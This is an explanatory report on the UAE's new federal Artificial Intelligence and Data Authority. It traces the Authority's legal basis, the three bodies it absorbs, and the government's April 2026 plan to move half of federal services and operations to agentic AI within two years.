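# The UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority

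## What was created in June 2026 and how the UAE is governed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority (the Authority) is a national body of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) responsible for artificial intelligence, government data and digital public services. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, approved its creation on 14 June 2026. It merges the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications (the AI Office), the digital government sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), and the UAE Data Office. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, chairs the Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet, the federal council of ministers. These details come from the official English announcement, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing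 "AI" and Data Authority*.

The Arabic version carried by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, *محمد بن راشد يعتمد إنشاء الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات* (2026), calls the body the "Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data", and some English accounts also include "Federal". Both the Arabic and English versions put the merger in the future tense, saying that powers and resources "will be" transferred. Ten days later, Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026) still reported that the government "is to establish" the body. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), the UAE Data Office never became fully operational, so at least one of the three parts of the merger had little to transfer.

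The prime minister's approval may have created an institution or only started the process of creating one. To tell which, readers need to know something about how the UAE makes law and normally sets up federal bodies.

### A federation of seven emirates

The UAE consists of the emirates of Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Fujairah and Ras Al Khaimah, each with a hereditary ruler. Its constitution dates from July 1971 and was provisional until 1996. Julie M. Simmons, in a country profile for the Forum of Federations, describes the constitution as a compromise between emirates that wanted a more centralised state and those that wanted to keep their autonomy. Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi argued for more centralisation, while Sheikh Rashid of Dubai traditionally argued for a looser union.

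The highest body is the Federal Supreme Council, where each of the seven emirates' rulers has one vote. Article 49 of *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, available in English on the government's UAE Legislation portal, requires five votes for a decision on a matter of substance. Those five must include Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so each of the two has a veto. The Council sets general policy, ratifies federal laws and elects the president and vice president from among its members for five-year terms. The president is Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the ruler of Abu Dhabi. He signs federal laws and appoints the prime minister with the Council's approval. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, who approved the Authority, is prime minister, vice president and ruler of Dubai.

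The prime minister chairs the Cabinet, which runs the government day to day. Under Article 60, the Cabinet drafts federal laws and the budget, issues the regulations that put laws into effect, and oversees federal departments. Those regulations may not amend or suspend a federal law, a limit that matters for any merger of bodies that have their own laws.

The UAE also has a Federal National Council of forty members, with eight seats each for Abu Dhabi and Dubai, six each for Sharjah and Ras Al Khaimah, and four for each of the remaining emirates. Each emirate decides how to select its members. The council debates bills, questions ministers and can vote to approve, amend or reject a draft law. But under Article 110 the president may issue a law that the council has rejected, as long as the Supreme Council ratifies it. The Cabinet can also prevent the council from discussing a subject by notifying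 it that the discussion would harm the country's high interests. The council's role is therefore in effect advisory.

The constitution divides subjects between the federation and the emirates. The federation both makes and carries out the law in the areas listed in Article 120, which include foreign affairs, defence, education, public health, and telephone and wireless services. It can also legislate in the areas listed in Article 121, such as banking, labour relations, company law and the main civil and criminal codes, but the emirates carry out much of that law. Articles 116 and 122 leave everything else to the emirates. Article 149 lets the emirates legislate on Article 121 subjects too, but under Article 151 a federal law overrides any conflicting emirate law, and the Federal Supreme Court settles disputes.

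Neither list mentions data, computing or digital government. Telecommunications are plainly federal, which is why the country has a single telecoms regulator. But the websites, records and software of Dubai's or Abu Dhabi's own government seem to fall to the emirate by default. Under Article 118, the emirates should harmonise their legislation "as far as possible", which is much weaker than an order. The June announcement fits this division. The Authority is to ensure that federal entities (the ministries, authorities and other bodies of the national government) comply with its standards, while its announced task for local governments is alignment and integration.

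### What a federal authority is and how one comes into being

A UAE ministry gets its powers from a general statute, ICNL's *Federal Law No. (1) of 1972* (1972), and from other federal laws. A federal authority normally has its own founding law, which lists what it may do and makes it a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

The usual founding instrument is a federal decree-law. An ordinary federal law goes from the Cabinet to the Federal National Council and then to the Supreme Council for ratification. A decree-law skips the Federal National Council, which only receives notice of it afterwards. Under Article 113, the president and the Cabinet can issue one when the matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is in recess, but they must put it before the Supreme Council within a week. UAE Legislation's *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي رقم (44) لسنة 2021 بشأن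 إنشاء مكتب الإمارات للبيانات* (2021) created the UAE Data Office this way.

The Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defence is a recent example whose creation is fully documented. The chairman of the Presidential Court, who is also a vice president and deputy prime minister, proposed it, and the Cabinet approved. The president signed the founding text, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025* (2025), on 8 September 2025. Article 2 makes the authority a legal person with financial and administrative independence, reporting to the Cabinet. Article 4 lists nineteen specific powers, from planning evacuations to running ambulances, and also covers any others the Cabinet assigns later.

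Under the same decree-law, the new authority replaces the Civil Defence Authority and takes over the National Ambulance company from the National Guard Command. The Cabinet transfers staff, property and budgets by resolution. Employees keep their salaries and accrued service until the new authority has its own regulations, and the old body's regulations stay in force until they are replaced. Funding comes from the federal budget and the authority's own revenue. Each emirate's own ambulance and civil defence services keep their powers, but they must give the federal authority the information it requests and take its policies into account when writing their own, duties that a press announcement could not impose on another government's departments.

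The president appointed Ahmed Ali Al Sayegh, the minister of health and prevention, as chairman through a separate federal decree. UAE Legislation's *UAE President issues a Federal Decree Law establishing the Federal Authority* (2025) announced the appointment on 12 October 2025, about five weeks after the law was signed. The portal's entry for the law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Regarding the Establishment of the Federal Authority* (2025), lists its signature on 8 September, publication in the Official Gazette on 15 September and entry into force on 1 January 2026. A law that could wait almost four months to take effect was hardly urgent, and decree-laws seem to have become a routine way to build institutions despite the urgency requirement in Article 113.

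Many federal authorities also have a board of directors. UAE Legislation's *Cabinet Resolution No. (40) of 2024* (2024) sets common rules for these boards. A board has between five and thirteen members, who normally serve renewable three-year terms. It is the highest authority within the entity and answers to the Cabinet. It approves the draft budget and organisational structure before they go to the government, and it proposes policies and draft laws. The director general, who runs the entity day to day, may not sit on the board. Whoever has the power to establish an entity can exempt it from some or all of these rules.

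Al Olama's title of chairman does not show that the new AI body has a board, because not every UAE authority has one. The Arabic title in Al Bayan translates simply as "head of the authority". The ambulance authority has a chairman and one or more directors general but no board. The Federal Authority for Government Communication, which replaced the government's media office under UAE Legislation's *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي رقم (24) لسنة 2024* (2024), has a single head who answers to the minister of cabinet affairs. The securities regulator does have a board, under UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Capital Market Authority* (2025). The National Media Authority has a head and a deputy, and the Cabinet may form a board of trustees for it, according to a notice from UAE Legislation.

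Compared with the ambulance case, the announcement of 14 June 2026 covers the early part of the process. It includes the prime minister's approval, the chairman's name, and lists of the authority's functions and the bodies it will absorb, but no decree-law number, decree of appointment, date of entry into force or Cabinet resolution moving staff. The government does not appear to have published a founding law by early December 2026, though one could exist unannounced, as the ambulance law did for some weeks.

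The government could also, in principle, use a lighter instrument, since Cabinet Resolution 40 recognises that a "regulatory resolution" can establish a federal entity. But the UAE Data Office was established by decree-law, and Cabinet regulations cannot amend federal laws, so dissolving it would seem to need another law or decree-law. In both the ambulance and the government communication cases, the new decree-law repealed the old one in its closing articles.

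The federal budget for 2026 is an ordinary law, the UAE Ministry of Finance's *قانون اتحادي رقم 1 لسنة 2026 في شأن ربط الميزانية العامة للاتحاد* (2026), which went through the Federal National Council and the Supreme Council. It estimates federal revenue at 92.4 billion dirhams, about $25 billion, and also covers the budgets of independent federal entities. The law was in place by March, three months before the Authority's announcement, so any money for the Authority in 2026 would have to come from the bodies it absorbs or from a later decision. Article 131 of the constitution requires a law, or a decree-law in cases of extreme urgency, for new spending and for transfers between parts of the budget.

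### Why two financial districts have their own data rules

Some of the country's most important businesses are in financial free zones, districts with their own civil and commercial law and their own regulators. Neither ordinary federal data law nor the law of an emirate governs how these businesses handle personal data. The two zones relevant to this report are the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM).

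The constitution provides for this arrangement. The rulers replaced the text of Article 121 through *Constitutional Amendment No (1) of 2003* (ACE Project, 2003), and the article now gives the federation alone the power to regulate financial free zones, including how far federal legislation applies inside them. The federation can therefore exempt a defined area from parts of federal law, and the zone writes its own rules in their place. The UAE also has many ordinary free zones for trade and industry, which federal legislation commonly defines as a separate category.

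The UAE therefore has three data protection regimes. A shop in the city of Dubai comes under the federal Personal Data Protection Law of 2021, a bank in the DIFC answers to the DIFC's commissioner of data protection, and a fund manager in the ADGM answers to a different commissioner. Morgan Lewis describes both commissioners as working independently, without reference to the federal law, and as having active enforcement records. Merging federal bodies does not by itself change these arrangements.

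The federal government has kept to the same boundary in its newest AI legislation, a decree-law on the use of AI in federal entities that does not apply to private companies, ordinary free zones or financial free zones. Al Bayan reported the decree-law on 8 December 2026 in *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026).

### What agentic AI means

Sheikh Mohammed described the Authority's purpose as a government that "runs on data and agentic AI". Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps towards a goal, including decisions and actions, with little or no human involvement.

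A chatbot can tell a driver how to renew an expiring licence, including which documents to bring, what the fee is and where to apply, but the driver still has to do those things. An agent given the same request would open the driver's file, check for unpaid fines and a valid eye test, ask for anything missing, take the payment, enter the new expiry date in the register and send out the licence. Both could use the same language model, but the agent also has access to other systems and can choose each step based on the result of the last. An agent's mistakes can therefore change the driver's legal position, not just misinform the driver.

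Agentic AI also differs from older automation, such as an online form that renews a licence without a clerk, where a programmer has fixed every step in advance. The government aims to deliver half of its services through agentic AI within two years, The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported in June. To measure progress toward that target, officials have to decide which systems count as agentic.

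The December decree-law makes a version of this distinction. According to Al Bayan, it excludes AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, and cannot independently set the course of the work or carry out procedures using other tools or systems. The law would therefore cover the licence agent but not the licence chatbot. A system that prepares the whole renewal and then waits for an official to press a button is harder to classify, and much would depend on whether it had chosen the steps itself. The Arabic wording is softer than the English. The June announcement's Arabic phrase for agentic AI, which appears alongside the English term, literally means "assisting artificial intelligence". The decree-law likewise treats AI systems as helping federal entities without taking over their powers.

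## Digital government, AI and data under three separate bodies, 2000 to 2025

The federal government began moving its services online in 2001, appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and created a data protection office by law in 2021. It gave each job to a different body. The telecoms regulator took on digital government and built most of the working systems. The AI Office promoted AI but had little legal power of its own. The UAE Data Office, which did have legal powers, never fully opened.

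### From e-government to a digital government regulator

Official sources give 2000, 2001 and 2011 as the year e-government began, largely because they count different things. Obaid Humaid Al Tayer, then minister of state for financial affairs, gave 2000 in remarks carried by Gulf News' *To raise levels of effectiveness and efficiency of services*. But the official timeline in TDRA's *Digital Transformation Enablers* (2021) lists only one e-government launch that year, Dubai's. The first federal service came in 2001, when the Ministry of Finance introduced the e-Dirham, an electronic way to pay government fees. *Promising E-government*, by the federal identity authority (ICP), starts with the e-Dirham, as does the UAE Government's *Press kit*. The UAE Government's *Digital transformation in the UAE* also starts with it but puts the launch of federal e-government in 2011, the year the national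 web portal opened, according to the press kit. For the federal government, 2001 is the better starting date.

The Ministry of Finance began planning shared infrastructure in June 2004, and the Prime Minister's Office wrote a strategy for better services in 2010. Around then the work passed to the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority, which a decree-law had established in 2003. TDRA's timeline dates this handover to 2009, while the press kit dates it to after 2011. Sheikh Mohammed made the change through a resolution that merged the General Information Authority, a federal body dating from 1982, into the regulator, according to Gulf News' *Online government services to be enhanced*. The regulator took over that body's budget and staff, whose pay stayed the same, and became responsible for supervising e-government and proposing policies and legislation for it.

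The regulator's founding law did not list digital government among its powers until 2020, although it had allowed the Cabinet to assign the regulator other work since at least 2008. So the UAE has a precedent for reassigning digital government years before rewriting the law.

On 22 May 2013 Sheikh Mohammed launched a mobile government programme, also called smart government, and gave the federal government two years to offer its services by phone. According to the UAE Government's *The UAE mGovernment initiative*, the regulator first published technical guidelines and then a roadmap with milestones up to 2015. The roadmap called for assessing each entity's capabilities and building shared resources. The regulator also ran a centre where government developers could get training and test their apps.

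Exactly two years after the launch, Sheikh Mohammed announced that the move to mobile services was 96.3% complete. People could get 337 priority services from 41 federal entities on their mobile phones. Of those entities, 32 had reached 100% and the other nine were between 90% and 99%. These figures cover only the services the government had classed as priorities, and they measure availability rather than use.

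Some of the shared systems from this period have outlasted the programme. FedNet, a network dating from 2015, connects federal entities' information systems and hosts government data. The Government Service Bus lets federal and local bodies exchange records, so one department can get a document from another instead of asking the applicant for a copy. According to TDRA, 151 government entities were using the bus by 2021 and had sent roughly half a billion transactions through it. TDRA also ran Tawasul 171, a call centre and website for complaints, questions and suggestions about federal services.

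### How UAE Pass works

UAE Pass, the national digital identity, is a phone app that people use to log in to services, sign documents and store official papers. It grew out of SmartPass, a single username and password for government services that dates from 2016. TDRA, Digital Dubai and the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority launched UAE Pass at the GITEX technology fair in 2018, with support from the interior ministry and the federal identity authority.

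To register, a user downloads the app and scans their Emirates ID, the national identity card. The user then checks the details from the card and completes a profile. Next, the phone's camera photographs the user's face, and the system checks the photo to prevent anyone from registering with another person's card. If the check succeeds, the account becomes fully trusted.

The user can then log in to participating government and private services with that one identity. The app can add a digital signature linked to the user's identity when a transaction needs one. Users can request digital versions of their official documents, keep them in the app's "digital vault" and share them with a service provider. A separate platform, UAE Verify, lets the recipient check that a document came from the official source. In 2021 TDRA counted 2.66 million registered users and 8,400 services.

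More than one body controls the systems behind the app. *Federal Decree-Law No. 46 of 2021*, which governs electronic transactions, names TDRA as the responsible authority. *The UAE's Electronic Transactions and Trust Services Law*, by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, explains that TDRA keeps the list of licensed trust service providers, the businesses that vouch for things like electronic signatures and seals. But the federal identity authority issues the digital identity, and it is not one of the bodies in the 2026 merger.

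### Digital government enters the regulator's law

In July 2020 Sheikh Mohammed named Hamad Al Mansoori, the telecoms regulator's director general, as head of digital government. The goal was "one digital window for the government", according to the UAE Cabinet's announcement, *President approves new structure of UAE Government*. On 27 September a decree-law added digital government to the regulator's name and powers. The regulator wrote in an article for the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, that it adopted its new identity as TDRA in April 2021.

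The amended telecoms law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree Law No. 3* (2003), lists nine digital government powers for TDRA. It could propose strategies, policies and legislation, issue rules and guides for digital services, and advise federal entities on technology. It could also run digital transformation projects, and build and manage systems for the whole federal government. It was responsible for working with other bodies on the security of those systems, raising the quality of services and monitoring their performance.

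TDRA was also to set technical standards for digital government and report to the Cabinet on how far federal entities complied. The nine powers do not include fining a ministry or stopping its project, so that report was TDRA's main means of enforcement. In 2021 TDRA was using a tool called Kias to evaluate 1,681 services from 36 government entities.

The law also gives TDRA a board of directors, an independent budget and the power to write its own employment rules without following the general federal ones. That could complicate the merger, because TDRA's digital government staff may have different employment terms from colleagues who come from an ordinary government office.

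The government credits the shared systems with large savings. The UAE Government's *National Digital Transformation Program impact*, dated November 2025, covers a set of 64 initiatives that TDRA began in 2014. It reports direct government savings of AED 20 billion, 530 million working hours saved across government entities, and savings of more than AED 368 billion for the public over a decade. These are the government's own estimates, and the public's savings include time and effort as well as money.

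### A minister and a strategy for AI

Omar Sultan Al Olama became minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017. He was the first minister in the world with that portfolio, according to his official UAE Cabinet biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. He has a business degree from the American University of Dubai and had worked in finance, telecoms, private business and government. In the future department of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, he had helped write UAE Centennial 2071, a plan to make the UAE the best country in the world by its hundredth anniversary.

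The government launched its AI strategy in the same month as his appointment. The UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* describes the strategy as the start of the "post-mobile government phase", so officials saw AI as the next stage of digital government from the beginning, but they gave the work to a new minister rather than the telecoms regulator.

The full document, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031. It has eight objectives:

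- build a reputation as a destination for AI
- deploy AI in priority sectors, including energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity
- develop a supportive environment for AI companies
- use AI in government services
- attract and train people for jobs that involve AI
- bring in leading researchers to work with industry
- provide the data and infrastructure needed to test AI
- ensure strong governance and effective regulation

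The strategy gave the AI Office, then simply the new minister's office, the supporting role of brokering partnerships, helping other ministries use AI and training people. The UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council supervised the strategy overall. Its members come from the federal government and all seven emirates, and Al Olama now chairs it. The AI Office's early work included funding research into an algorithm that detects tuberculosis in X-rays.

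The strategy's best-known number is AED 335 billion, about $91 billion, in extra economic output. This is an estimate of the potential gain, although Morgan Lewis calls it an economic target. The strategy estimates how far existing technology could raise output in each industry, assuming that every industry would automate as much as possible, and arrives at a 26% increase. The calculation has no date, but Al Olama's foreword links it to the vision for 2031 and says "up to" AED 335 billion.

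The strategy also cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI will add AED 353 billion to GDP by 2030. It calls the similarity to its own estimate "almost a coincidence" because the methods differ. PwC's figure is 13.6% of GDP, which implies an economy of about AED 2.6 trillion, while the strategy's 26% implies one of only about AED 1.3 trillion.

The same document cites a less familiar estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administrative support, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. Around 70% of working Emiratis had public sector jobs, so automating government would heavily affect citizens. The strategy warns that the predictions could be wrong, partly because they relied on American job descriptions.

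### The AI Office's wider portfolio

The July 2020 restructuring that made Al Mansoori head of digital government also expanded Al Olama's job. He became minister of state for artificial intelligence, digital economy and remote work applications, and the AI Office took its long name from that title. Sheikh Mohammed said that about half of federal authorities would merge with other authorities or ministries. But he kept AI and digital government apart, and named separate heads of cybersecurity, government services, and government strategy and innovation.

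The digital economy part of the portfolio had its own goal, which Al Olama's official biography describes as doubling the digital economy's contribution to non-oil GDP within a decade. Gulf News' *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy* gives a forecast that AI alone will contribute up to 20% of non-oil GDP by 2031.

Inside government, the AI Office worked mainly through training and advice. From late 2018 it offered courses to prepare employees to serve as AI experts, or "ambassadors", in their own entities. Each employee had to complete a project related to their job. The strategy also aimed to train every minister and director general.

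These ambassadors resemble the chief AI officers that many governments and companies now have, but there is little evidence of a network of such officers in federal entities. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed appoints 22 Chief AI Officers* (2024) shows that the 22 officers announced in June 2024 work for Dubai's government. The UAE Government's portal page on the role, *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* (2025), is about Al Olama and lists no officers in individual ministries.

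The AI Office also published an AI ethics guide in December 2022, covering fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. *AI in the UAE* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the guide as non-binding and the AI Office as leading federal AI oversight by providing strategic direction and coordinating national programmes. It is not clear that a ministry would break any rule by ignoring the office's advice.

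Al Olama's personal influence was probably greater than his office's formal powers. He became director general of the Prime Minister's Office in February 2023, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle*. He took the same position in the Dubai Crown Prince's Office that year, according to the Milken Institute's *His Excellency Omar Sultan Al Olama*. He is also vice chairman of the Higher Committee for Government Digital Transformation, so he had a formal role in digital government before the merger put him in charge of it.

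### A data office that existed mainly on paper

On 20 September 2021, President Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan signed the law creating the UAE Data Office and issued the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which contains the main rules the office was to enforce. The Cabinet announced both laws in November.

The UAE Government's official English translation, *Federal Decree by Law No. (44) of 2021* (2021), calls the body the Emirates Data Office. Article 2 makes it a financially and administratively independent legal person affiliated with the Cabinet, so it was separate from TDRA and the AI Office.

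Article 3 gives the office eleven powers. It was to propose data protection policies, strategies and legislation, and supervise them once the Cabinet approved them. It would approve standards for monitoring compliance with federal data protection law, and carry out the monitoring and investigations itself. It would also issue guides and instructions, set up a system for complaints and appeals, and receive and verify complaints. Four more powers cover public awareness, research, proposals for international agreements and representing the country abroad. The last allows other laws or the Cabinet to give the office further powers.

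Despite the office's broad name, its specific powers all concern data protection. None covers the quality or format of government records, or how ministries should share them. Article 3 itself does not mention fines.

A director general, whose appointment and rank would be set by federal decree, was to run the office with no board above them. The director general would hire staff under the ordinary federal employment rules, sign contracts and send the Cabinet an annual report. The law does not set staff numbers or describe any departments. Funding was to come from the federal budget, the office's own revenue and any grants the Cabinet approved.

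Under Article 9, TDRA was to provide the office with administrative and logistical support for the first two years. The Arabic text on the UAE Legislation portal adds "of its work", which suggests that the period starts when the office begins operating. The Cabinet was to issue the resolutions for this support on the director general's proposal, so the office seems to have needed a director general before it could receive the support.

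Several sources indicate that the office never fully started work. The legal database DataGuidance's *United Arab Emirates Federal* lists the regulator under the PDPL as "not yet operational". On the official portal, the UAE Government's *Data protection laws* still states that the office "will act" as the federal data regulator. Morgan Lewis wrote that the office never became "fully operational", which could mean that some preparatory work took place, but the firm added that no authority was clearly responsible for overseeing private companies. None of these sources includes a government explanation for the delay.

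Meanwhile, other bodies continued to make plans for data. After a workshop with federal and local officials in March 2015, the telecoms regulator had written a big data strategy on how government should collect and share data. The AI strategy then proposed a national data-sharing programme with a single standard for "AI-ready" data. It acknowledged that the UAE was behind on open data, with 537 public datasets compared with 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada.

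### Who would set the rules for a government chatbot?

Suppose a federal ministry had wanted to put a generative AI chatbot on its website in 2025 to answer questions about people's work permits. Users would log in with UAE Pass, and the chatbot would fetch their records through the Government Service Bus. The ministry would log each conversation and might later want to use the logs to improve the system. All three bodies had some claim to set rules for those logs.

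TDRA had the clearest claim, because its 2020 powers covered standards for digital services and the shared systems that the chatbot would use. Latham & Watkins also cites generative AI on government portals as an example of what TDRA oversaw. The AI Office could base a claim on its ethics guide, which includes privacy and transparency, and on the AI strategy's plan for a common data standard. That plan favoured making more data available to train AI, while the Data Office's job was to protect personal information.

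The Data Office's claim came from its power to propose data protection policies and issue guidance. Decree-Law 44 did not limit the office's policy work to private companies, although how far the PDPL applies to government bodies is a separate question. There were also two possible routes for complaints, with Tawasul 171 taking those about federal services and the Data Office meant to receive those about data protection.

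These overlapping claims probably caused less conflict than one would expect from the laws. TDRA had working systems and could report the ministry to the Cabinet, while the AI Office's guide was optional. Latham & Watkins's October 2025 overview of the country's AI authorities did not mention the Data Office at all. A user who thought the ministry had misused a conversation could call 171 to complain about the service, but the office that was supposed to investigate data protection complaints was not fully operating.

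## The plan to run half of federal work on AI agents, April to June 2026

Sheikh Mohammed approved the Authority a little over seven weeks after launching the Agentic AI Project, which the Authority will have to support. On 23 April 2026 he announced that the federal government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. By mid-June the project had its own chain of command, a training plan for 80,000 employees, four AI agents and a 90-day assignment for 50 federal entities.

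### What counts as half of government

Sheikh Mohammed presented the project as a step beyond putting services online. The agents would evaluate results and make improvements "in real time", according to the Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government expected lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. It planned to introduce the systems in phases, checking their performance and impact before wider use.

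Two years from the announcement is April 2028. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on the official portal, gives the date as "by 2028", which could mean a few months earlier.

It is less clear what the 50% is a share of, because sectors, services and operations are different things. A ministry with ten services might receive a million requests a year, 900,000 of them for one service. If it converted the other nine, it could truthfully report that 90% of its services used agents, while 90% of requests still went through the old system. The official wording also varies. A Cabinet announcement in May refers to services and operations but not sectors, while a June announcement includes all three. None of the official announcements up to 10 June gives a baseline or a rule for counting.

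The target could be easy or very hard to meet, depending on what officials choose to count, as they did with priority services in the mobile government programme.

Sheikh Mohammed tied the deadline to officials' careers. During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the new system, their speed in implementing its standards, their understanding of the technology and their use of AI to create new ways of working. Business Today's *World's first AI-run government* (2026) reduces these to three measures: speed of adoption, quality of implementation and ability to redesign work. The official English text does not list quality separately. Without published weights for each measure, people outside government cannot tell whether speed counts for more than quality.

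### Collecting data once

The Cabinet approved two data policies at its 23 April meeting, and they may have been the most practical decisions of the day, because an agent can finish a request only if it can get the necessary records. The digital records policy makes digital records the official source of core data for government services, and requires a guide to those records and continuous checks on their quality. Under the data sharing policy, government collects information once and shares it securely between entities, so people do not have to submit it again to each department.

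The federal government had adopted this principle five years earlier. Under Article 5 of the UAE Government's *Digital Customer and Digital Government Service Policy* (2021), federal entities were not to ask people or businesses for information the government already had. They were also to stop asking, "where possible", for documents that another government body had issued.

The 2021 policy included a method for doing this. The entity that first created or obtained a type of data would keep the reference register, the single authoritative copy. Other federal entities had to use that register instead of building their own databases of the same information. They had to exchange data through the Government Service Bus, not through direct links between departments. Entities also needed a person's consent to share documents, and had to inform the person of who had used the documents and how.

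The official account of the April meeting does not explain why the Cabinet approved the principle again. Some entities may not have followed the earlier policy, since "where possible" gave them an easy excuse. The new policy is also broader. The 2021 version applied to federal entities, while the 2026 version is meant to integrate data across federal bodies, local governments and the private sector. The announcement includes a promise to protect privacy but does not mention individual consent or explain how a federal policy would oblige an emirate to share its records.

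At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a guide for digital government projects. It encourages entities to run feasibility studies and pilots, reuse shared tools such as digital identity, and avoid duplicating each other's systems.

### The chain of command

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president, deputy prime minister and chairman of the Presidential Court, oversees the project. On 28 April Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The renamed council, with Sheikh Mansour as chairman, gave him a second way to supervise the project.

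According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council monitors how well federal entities carry out government policy. It also reviews the policies, strategies and draft laws those entities submit and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. Its AI work includes supervising plans and projects that expand the use of AI in federal operations.

Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs the project under Sheikh Mansour. In April he became chairman of a "dedicated taskforce". By 10 June he was chairman of the project's Executive Committee, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026). Later that month, TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* listed him as chairman of the project's National Committee. These could be three names for the same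 group or separate bodies.

On 18 May the Cabinet added a level inside each entity. The minister or head leads a team of senior officials responsible for services, operations, digital transformation and AI, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. By mid-June the full chain was as follows:

| Level | Who leads it | Role in the project |
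|---|---|---|
| President | Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed | Sets the overall direction |
| Cabinet | Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid | Approves policies, services and each entity's role |
| Oversight | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed | Supervises the project and chairs the renamed ministerial council |
| Execution | Mohammad Al Gergawi | Drives the work and follows up with entities |
| Services track | Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister of cabinet affairs | Helps entities select services for conversion |
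| Operations and institutional support track | Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general | Identifies internal work for conversion |
| Federal entity | Its minister or head | Sets targets and indicators, and carries out the conversion |

This structure gives the project senior backing, but the people who deliver it also judge it. Each entity's team sets its own targets and indicators, and every official above the team has a stake in the project's success. The announcements do not mention an outside auditor.

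They also name no role for TDRA, the AI Office or the UAE Data Office. Al Olama attended a progress briefing on 12 May and spoke at the project's retreat on 20 May, but Al Gergawi was in charge. So the project began without a defined role for the body that ran the government's shared data systems, although its staff may have been involved out of public view.

Planning and delivery overlapped from the start. Emirates 24/7's *Sheikh Maktoum directs FTA to prepare for UAE plan* (2026) reports that on 30 April Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the finance minister, told the Federal Tax Authority to start preparing. At the 12 May briefing, Al Gergawi said his team had begun identifying the "requirements and mechanisms" needed to reach 50%, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. This suggests that the government chose its target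 before working out in detail how to meet it.

### A service list and training for 80,000 people

The Cabinet approved the services for phase one on 18 May, in four categories: services for citizens, services for residents, business services and general public services. The official statement does not name any of the services or give their number, so outsiders could not use it to measure later progress.

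At the same meeting the Cabinet ordered training in agentic AI for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. The programme has separate groups for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. Universities and technology companies helped develop it. The government also plans a learning platform that uses AI to adapt courses to each employee's job and current skills. Nine technology companies joined the training effort in November, as Ata reported in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

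The number of trainees is larger than some official figures for the workforce. The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) says its AI assistant serves "more than 50,000" federal employees. The training may include staff of bodies outside FAHR's system, but neither FAHR nor the Cabinet explains the difference.

### The first four agents

On 20 May more than 400 ministers, senior officials and media officials met in Abu Dhabi for a national retreat on the project, where the government launched four agents. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* gives each of them a sentence:

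- The procurement agent helps purchasing teams find suppliers and streamlines their workflow.
- The tax auditing agent improves the checking of data and the review of tax files, with the aim of faster audits and better compliance.
- The "customer happiness" agent quickly finds information for service staff, who then reply to the customer.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technical teams fix faults.

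Most of these agents are described as assistants for employees. The customer happiness agent is described as finding information and leaving the rest to a person, so it would hardly count as agentic by the usual definition. The technical support agent comes closest to acting alone, because it "manages" services as well as helping staff. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) gives similar descriptions and adds no technical detail. The agents may do more than these summaries suggest, but the government did not announce which entities were using them, what systems they could change or when they needed an employee's approval.

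The tax agent may be the most sensitive of the four. At the end of April the Federal Tax Authority had 743,000 businesses and individuals registered for corporate tax and 587,000 for value added tax (VAT). An agent that only checks whether figures match could save auditors time with little risk, but one that chooses whom to audit could affect many people, even if a human writes every final decision. The tax authority already had FTAGPT, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about tax law, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's FTA launches AI tools to simplify tax filing, support taxpayers* (2025). Nothing published links it to the new auditing agent.

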